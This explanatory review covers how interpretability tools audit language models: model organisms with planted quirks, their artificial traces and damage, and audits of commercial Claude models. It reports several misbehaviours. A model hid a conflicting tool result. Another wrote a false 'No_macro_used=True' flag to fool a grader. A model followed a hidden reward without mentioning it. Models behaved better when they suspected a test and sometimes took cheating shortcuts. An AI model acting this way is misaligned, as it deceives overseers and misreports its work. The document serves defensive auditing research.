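A quirk that appears more often is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often. The baking errors appeared in roughly 30% of relevant answers, the preference for Italian food in 12% and the submarines in 75%. Even without the quirk, OLMo mentioned submarines in 21% of its answers on military subjects. AuditBench did not match its models this way, so differences between its groups may partly reflect how often a behaviour appears.

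The researchers also made 96 models by distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's answers. The teachers were the models with planted quirks and ordinary models instructed to show the quirk. Each student started as an ordinary Gemma model if its teacher was OLMo, and vice versa, to avoid a known effect in which a model passes on traits to a student of the same origin through unrelated data.

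### How much the training method mattered

For the main test, Szablewski and colleagues ran each model and its reference version on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk, then subtracted the reference activations. An activation oracle described the differences, and another language model used the descriptions to guess what the training had introduced. The table shows how often judges accepted the guess.

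| Models | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained with DPO | 5.6% |

The models in each group showed their quirks about equally often, so behaviour alone doesn't explain these gaps. An auditor who had tested the oracle only on directly trained models would have greatly overestimated its chances of success on the students. Even the 41.1% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested two layers of each model and reported the better one.

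Oracles and steering had their lowest or second-lowest scores on models trained with integrated DPO, for almost every quirk and base model. This supports the objection that planted behaviours are easier to find than real ones, because integrated DPO is the closest of the seven methods to how a developer might introduce a quirk by accident. The logit lens was an exception on the Italian-food models, where it scored higher on the integrated version than on several others.

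The researchers suggest that directly trained models are easier to read partly because the text used to plant a quirk is unnatural, whereas students are trained only on the teacher's normal answers, some of which contain the quirk. However, the students of instructed teachers were also trained on a model's own answers, and the oracles did well on those students. Some of them showed the quirk in unrelated conversations, which may have made them easier to identify.

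The researchers also trained models on new submarine examples generated with a language model, instead of existing answers rewritten to mention submarines. These models showed the quirk about as often but were generally harder to interpret. Shuffling the order of the data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the baking quirk, where most scores were already low.

No planting method consistently made quirks easiest to detect, and the ranking of methods often changed with the quirk, the tool or the base model. A developer who tests a tool on a single model organism therefore can't know whether it was an easy one, which is why the researchers call the choice of organism a lottery.

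### SAEs and reference models

SAEs performed too poorly for Szablewski and colleagues to include them in the main comparison. The researchers ranked the features that were more active than in the reference version and had a judge count how many were related to the quirk. The judge also marked some features as relevant when the model had a different quirk, so they used those scores to estimate how high a model could score by chance. Only one of 12 models exceeded that threshold, with 6.2% of its features judged relevant compared with 5.7% expected at most by chance.

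When the prompts were about military matters, the relevant features exceeded the chance level in all five submarine models. The SAE could therefore detect the quirk once prompts triggered it, but an auditor would first have to know to ask about military matters. The test used one ready-made SAE with about 16,000 features, a single layer and existing feature labels, and a larger dictionary might have done better.

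The strongest results depended on having an earlier version of the model. In an OLMo model trained on submarine conversations, the logit lens gave words related to the quirk 69% of the total probability when applied to the difference between the model's activations and the earlier version's, and about 0.001% when applied to the model's activations alone. The gap was usually much smaller, but auditors who lack a clean earlier version should not expect scores like those in the table.

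### Whether unrelated data hides the quirk

Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data weakened the trace, and they recommended it as a way to make model organisms more realistic. Szablewski and colleagues mixed quirk data with an equal amount of unrelated data and found no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons between OLMo models, mixing substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four.

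Minder and colleagues kept the number of fine-tuning documents fixed as they added web text. This sometimes weakened the planted belief as well as the trace, so part of the reduction in the trace may have come from weaker beliefs. Szablewski and colleagues instead kept the frequency of the quirk constant, which sometimes took much more training. Their OLMo model with baking errors needed 2,688 preference pairs without unrelated data, but 13,504 in total with it.

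The amount of training could also explain the difference. Minder and colleagues found that training on fewer documents weakened the trace. The document-trained OLMo models in the eight comparisons were each trained on at most 1,440 texts, so they may have had less of a trace to dilute. The mixing experiments also used different tools to read the models. The results show that a mixed model is not necessarily a harder test, but they don't rule out that mixing helps after heavy training on a single subject.

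### Damaged model organisms

Planting a behaviour can also harm a model in unrelated ways. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) compared several public collections of models with planted behaviours, including AuditBench, with the original models. Most did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, but followed instructions less reliably and had less consistent preferences.

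Some of the damage done by planting a behaviour makes it easier to find. The researchers ran the Qwen3-14B versions of AuditBench's document-trained models without telling them that they were PRISM-4, the fictitious model in their training documents. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% still mentioned PRISM-4 or its invented developer. In a sample of these, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of that group also described the hidden behaviour as established fact. If the sample is representative, roughly 3% of all completions revealed the hidden behaviour unprompted, so an auditor could find it just by reading enough of them.

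One of AuditBench's developers replied that the main results came from the Llama versions, and that the Qwen models' broken reasoning probably came from a new chat format without reasoning. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, because a model trained to flatter or write poetry should be expected to follow instructions less well. But the commenter agreed that the planted behaviours were too prominent for a demanding auditing test.

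A third commenter's team had found similar leaks in many public model organisms. Its method samples many completions from a model and selects those to which the model assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. An auditor given these completions had an average detection rate of 73% on AuditBench, higher than with any other tool the team had compared. Since the auditor only reads text, planted behaviours can also make black-box methods look more effective than they would be on real behaviours, so the objection is not a reason to favour black-box methods over white-box tools.

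Other damage can make a tool look worse than it is. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues, who had retrained some of Pando's car models, proposed checking model organisms for general ability and naturalness as well as for the planted behaviour. They measured general knowledge with MMLU and conversation with a chat benchmark. To measure the naturalness of a model's reasoning, they had a judge guess whether a worked maths solution came from the model organism or its base model:

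naturalness = the smaller of 2 · (1 − d) and 1

Here d is the share of correct guesses. The score is 1 if the judge guesses at random and 0 if it is always right. Pando's original car models averaged 0.467, so the judge was right about 77% of the time. They also kept only 86% of the base model's chat score. Retraining them with DPO on the same decision rules recovered much of the loss on both scores. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat scores had recovered most.

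The same researchers examined 19 of the lottery's OLMo models. The logit lens worked better on models that were closer to the base model. Its performance had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge scores and 0.61 with chat quality. A poor result on a damaged model organism may therefore understate how well the tool could work on an undamaged one. This weakens the argument that a tool that fails on an easy planted behaviour would also fail on a real one.

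With 19 models, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.76 runs from about 0.47 to 0.90. The models also have three different quirks, and a quirk that is easy to read might also be one that researchers can plant with little damage. The Pando comparison largely avoids this problem because its two models have the same rule. But both results are correlational and concern the logit lens more than other tools.

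### A test with medical biases

Wang and colleagues then built their own models from Llama 3.1 8B, each with one bias in how it answered medical questions. Some chose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and others chose low doses for Asian patients. They kept the 163 models in which the bias appeared often enough with the relevant patients and rarely enough with others. An investigator agent saw ten of a model's answers, could ask the model more questions, and then described the bias. A judge scored each description from 1 to 5.

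The agent did best on race and worst on age. This matched how often the models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, which was in 79% of biased answers for race, 44% for gender and 9% for age. The researchers had trained the models only to choose answers, so they had not planted this reasoning. All three white-box tools helped with race, but honesty steering made the agent worse at finding the age bias. In one case, the steered model invented a prescription for lithium, and the agent pursued a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium without ever testing whether the patient's age affected the answers.

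Being closer to the base model did not always make a bias easier to find. Among models with the race bias, those with better medical knowledge had more relevant words in their Jacobian lens output (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, those with better chat quality had fewer relevant words (−0.40). Damage to a model can therefore raise or lower a tool's score, so researchers can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount.

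### Making the tests more realistic

The simplest improvement is to match how often a behaviour appears, which Szablewski and colleagues recommend as a minimum standard. This prevents a tool from getting credit for finding a behaviour that was merely more frequent. But two models can show a quirk equally often when prompted and still differ elsewhere. The researchers had to exclude the submarine models trained on documents because the OLMo versions' ordinary answers gave the quirk away.

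DPO seems to do less damage than training on example answers. In the medical experiment, it preserved 10 to 17 percentage points more of the base model's accuracy on medical questions for all three biases. But Wang and colleagues had to add a term that directly rewards the chosen answer. Without it, the age bias appeared in only 17% of relevant answers instead of 63%, and many of the models repeated one word or stopped after a few words.

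The researchers also recommend merging, which averages the trained model's weights with the base model's:

merged weights = (1 − q) · base weights + q · trained weights

A q of 1 leaves the trained model unchanged, and a q of 0 restores the base model. For one model with the age bias, a q of 0.8 kept the bias while recovering some general ability. At 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak to count. Merged models had the best overall scores for ability and naturalness, but they improved only slightly on DPO alone, from 0.958 to 0.970 for age and by less for the other biases. Of the 315 merged models, 58 still showed their bias reliably enough, compared with 34 of the 72 unmerged DPO models.

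Merging is also unlikely to remove an artificial mark. It multiplies the weight change by q without altering its direction, so a tool that extracts the dominant directions of that change would find the same ones. For small changes, the difference in activations should also keep roughly the same direction. Merging may therefore repair a model's general ability without making it harder to audit.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much other data as the planted behaviour can tolerate, but Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data by default. In their medical models, adding chat data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, partly because the models adopted its formatting. With one dataset, the share of solutions with bulleted lists rose from 1.5% to 11.1%. These models' activations had almost no readable trace before mixing, so there was little to remove.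 Mixing could still be worthwhile for the lottery's document-trained baking models, in which about a quarter of the words read from activation differences were related to the quirk. Measuring the trace first would help developers decide whether to mix.

Distilling a model from a teacher trained with DPO takes far less computation than repeating a model's preference training, and oracles did at least as badly on the distilled models. Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend including distilled models in benchmarks, along with models made in several other ways. A tool that succeeds on all of them is less likely to depend on an artificial trace left by one method. However, a model can be hard to audit without being realistic. Arcadia Alignment and Wang and colleagues both warn that developers could optimise for measures of naturalness without making their models any more like the ones auditors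 will face.

The lottery's main limitation is that its models, at about a billion parameters, are probably too small for sophisticated deception. A planted preference for Italian food is a poor substitute for it. The integrated method also changed only one stage of training. The researchers expect quirks that enter earlier to be even harder to detect, but they have not tested this. The results are good evidence that the method of planting can change a tool's score severalfold, but an auditor can't use them to work out how much to discount a score from a much larger model.

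## Behaviours that nobody planted

Anthropic has also used interpretability tools on its commercial models before release, to investigate behaviours that nobody planted. These audits avoid the artificial traces that planting can leave, but there are no known answers to check their findings against. If a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a commercial model as suspicious of its user, nobody can look up whether that is true, whereas a grader can confirm an investigator agent's report that the Haiku model knows about the Oxford study, because that knowledge was planted.

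Auditors therefore have to confirm a finding by other means. They can search the training data for examples that would have taught the behaviour, or change the model's activations or the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. They need such checks because NLAs invent details, and because good reconstruction doesn't guarantee truth, as the Qwen experiment in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* showed. But these checks all start from a finding, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from them.

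It also matters whether a tool found a behaviour or explained one that somebody had already noticed. An explanation can help developers fix a problem, but it doesn't reduce the number of problems that an audit misses.

### A switch into Russian

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. This behaviour was visible in the answers, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for its cause. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka in English and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions already referred to Russian before the word "vodka", and suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

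They then counted references to languages in the descriptions of five conversations, each with a switch into a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the switch and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. An NLA that mentioned foreign languages at random would not have produced this pattern.

The model seemed fixated on the user's "real" language despite having very little evidence of it, which made the researchers suspect a fault in the fine-tuning data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, a model could learn to guess that language from small cues in the translation. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

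This is the best-confirmed of the production findings because the faulty data exists independently of the NLA's output. Removing the data and retraining the model would better test whether that data caused the switching.

### An ignored tool result

An automated behavioural audit showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when the output was wrong or surprising. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code-execution tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. The instructions also said the user could not see the tool's output, so the model might have been exploiting this to mislead the user.

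The NLA's descriptions suggested a more innocent explanation, that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later returned to that answer. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive.

They checked the explanation with attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem, before the model called the tool. These features and one for the tool's 92 both influenced the final answer, but the earlier calculation influenced it more.

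The graphs are good evidence of where 491 came from, but weaker evidence about intent, because a model could prefer its own calculation and still conceal the conflict. The conclusion that the model had not planned to deceive is based on earlier NLA descriptions not mentioning deception, and an NLA can leave things out.

### A flag for the grader

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview first reported a more troubling example, from a training transcript. The model had to complete a task without using macros, which are short commands that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and put "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The NLA's descriptions presented this flag as a way to mislead a presumed grader. The model's written output contained none of this reasoning.

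The macro and the false flag were visible in the script, so a careful reader could have caught the cheating without an NLA. The NLA added a possible motive, which is much harder to confirm than the cause of the language switching.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a similar motive in a simpler setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but almost always gave an even one with it, and never mentioned the reward.

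To test whether the reward had caused this, the researchers edited the NLA's description of the token at the end of the formula, changing references to a reward into references to a penalty. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The edit didn't insert any numbers, so it can't have worked just by making the inserted words more likely to appear in the answer.

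This supports the NLA's account of the number task, but the behaviour depended on the size of the reward and did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface. The same evidence does not confirm the motive in the Mythos transcript, which came from a different model doing a different task.

Another part of the Mythos Preview audit comes closer to using tools to find behaviour. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card's work on the model's internals, a program scanned training transcripts and flagged those in which SAE features reached the 99th percentile of their activity. The flagged transcripts included episodes of strategic manipulation and attempts to get around security. In one, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.

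Such a scan can direct auditors to a transcript that nobody had reason to read. But a percentile cut-off always flags something, even when a model has behaved perfectly, so a person or another model still has to judge the results. The scan also needs a feature that corresponds to the problem. A fair test would compare the scan with a language model reading the same transcripts, since some of the misconduct was visible in the text.

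### Whether the explanations were hard to guess

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues asked whether an NLA was needed to come up with these explanations. They described four behaviours from the NLA study to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training data predates the study, and asked each model for its five best hypotheses about the causes, which they did not reveal. The behaviours included the language switching, the ignored tool result and a case of "answer thrashing", in which Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 although its own working gave 24. The reported cause was that the model had memorised the problem with a wrong answer.

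For each behaviour, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The lowest result, 6 of 10, was for Opus 4.5 on the language switching. For the ignored tool result, both models always guessed the published cause first.

The people who wrote these descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the guessing easier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also defend NLAs as a way to form hypotheses, because auditors often start with only a vague idea of what to ask. The researchers found it hard to think of a question for an activation oracle that would have revealed how early the model represented its user as Russian.

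Still, Karvonen and colleagues make a reasonable case that once someone has noticed a behaviour, the harder task is telling which explanation is right. AuditBench agents had trouble forming hypotheses because they also had to discover the behaviour.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

An explanation should help predict what a model will do when circumstances change. Karvonen and colleagues used this idea in August 2026 to score tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They studied two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B, and most of their prompts came from real users.

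They sampled 30 responses to each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 looked for unexpected behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of them. An investigator agent then edited the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit. In one case, a user asked Gemma to explain a script containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for example by giving it as 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" caused the error, which occurred in only 1 of 30 responses after the agent changed them to "a" and "b".

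In the test, a predictor model read the original transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the results clear, the researchers used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. The correct answers came from running the edits, so they didn't depend on anyone's explanation being right.

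Some predictors could also make five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. They could not edit the prompt or steer the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 predictions about Gemma.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
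| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the predictions, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's considerably worse. With Opus as the predictor, the difference from the baseline stayed between −0.012 and +0.004 when the number of calls or tokens per call changed. On short transcripts, giving the predictor the NLA's description of every token did not help either.

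A judge found that the NLA output contained at least one hint of the proposed cause in 47% of cases where the edit mattered and 30% of cases where it didn't. But most of the hints repeated what the transcript already showed, and adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUC by just 0.001.

The tools also tended to bias Opus towards predicting that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. In one misleading case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name the user had not mentioned and Gemma had copied from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

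The same kinds of tools had helped with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this was because the planted concept stood out, as when a Taboo model represents "gold" although the word appears nowhere in the conversation. In the new test, the cause of the behaviour was usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter name. A tool that reports what is in the prompt gives little indication of which part matters, as Pando had also shown.

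An unspoken motive, like the one suggested for the Mythos script, may be more like "gold", so the result leaves open whether NLAs can reveal one. The researchers also excluded behaviours without a clear cause. Anyone with access to the model could have run the edits instead of predicting their results, but the researchers present the test as a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle, and they consider failure on it a bad sign for those harder cases.

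Training a predictor on the results of such edits worked better than giving it tools. After training on 36,824 claims about its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Opus did from the transcript. However, a Llama model trained on the same kind of data about Qwen did equally well, so Qwen showed no sign of using special access to its own internals.

### Unspoken test awareness

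A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Auditors can look for this suspicion in its written reasoning, but it may not appear there. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but one of the NLA's descriptions read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

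To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues drew 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a grader read the NLA's descriptions of them. They counted the transcript as test-aware if the grader flagged any of the 50. The grader agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 97% of 186 descriptions.

For comparison, the researchers applied the measure to 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using its coding agent. It flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations, and they treated this 4% as an approximate noise floor. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% in ordinary use of its chat service.

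Two flags in 50 transcripts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14% (the upper 95% confidence limit), so a result just above 5% is weak evidence by itself. The low rate in the chat service makes the larger figures more convincing. Some descriptions on SWE-bench named the benchmark, so part of the 26% may reflect recognition of familiar problems rather than suspicion of a safety test.

On the blackmail test, the NLA measure gave a lower figure for suspicion than a simple reading of the text. This was the only evaluation on which the model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. Responses ran to thousands of tokens, and the voiced suspicion took up a small part of them. If it took up 1%, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss it 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the voiced suspicion did not express it, so sampling was not the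 only problem.

Nobody can observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measure of test awareness moved in the expected direction. They steered the model towards and away from test awareness on six evaluations, and the measure rose and fell as expected on all six. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were within the noise.

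These results are good evidence that the measure tracks test awareness, but a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time, because the rate also depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each token's description had an independent 0.5% chance of being flagged, the measure would flag 5% of transcripts with 10 sampled tokens, 22% with 50 and 63% with 200. Researchers can use the measure to compare two evaluations or two versions of a prompt if they apply the same procedure to both.

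A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the model could then find clues it had missed by rereading the conversation, or could answer dishonestly. They expect an NLA to be less prone to the first problem because it receives one activation at a time, but they acknowledge that it could also infer things that the activation does not contain.

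### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Anthropic's more recent system cards use internals mainly to check how far to trust its behavioural tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, discusses this work under the reliability of its alignment assessment. The card also describes the model as unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes it less reassuring when the model doesn't mention suspecting a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

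The system card for Mythos 5.2 goes further by trying to measure whether evaluation awareness affects what the model does. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools' output connects the awareness to a concrete choice. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

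The post objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without its suspicions, Mythos 5.2 might have behaved much worse in those transcripts, or about the same. The scores also depend on linking a belief to a choice, and Karvonen and colleagues found that NLA output almost never states such a link. If the investigator's tools have the same limitation, the judge may be inferring the link from the transcript. The rise from one model to the next is therefore more informative than the 43% itself.

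Changing the prompt is a more direct way to measure the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a small experiment in a programming environment that tempts models to cheat. When the prompt included a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

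According to the post, the results are very tentative, and the comparison covers one environment. The added line could also have worked as a warning not to cheat, which is different from a suspicion the model forms itself. Auditors who can change activations could test the reverse by steering a model away from test awareness, as in the Opus 4.6 audit, and measuring whether it cheats more.
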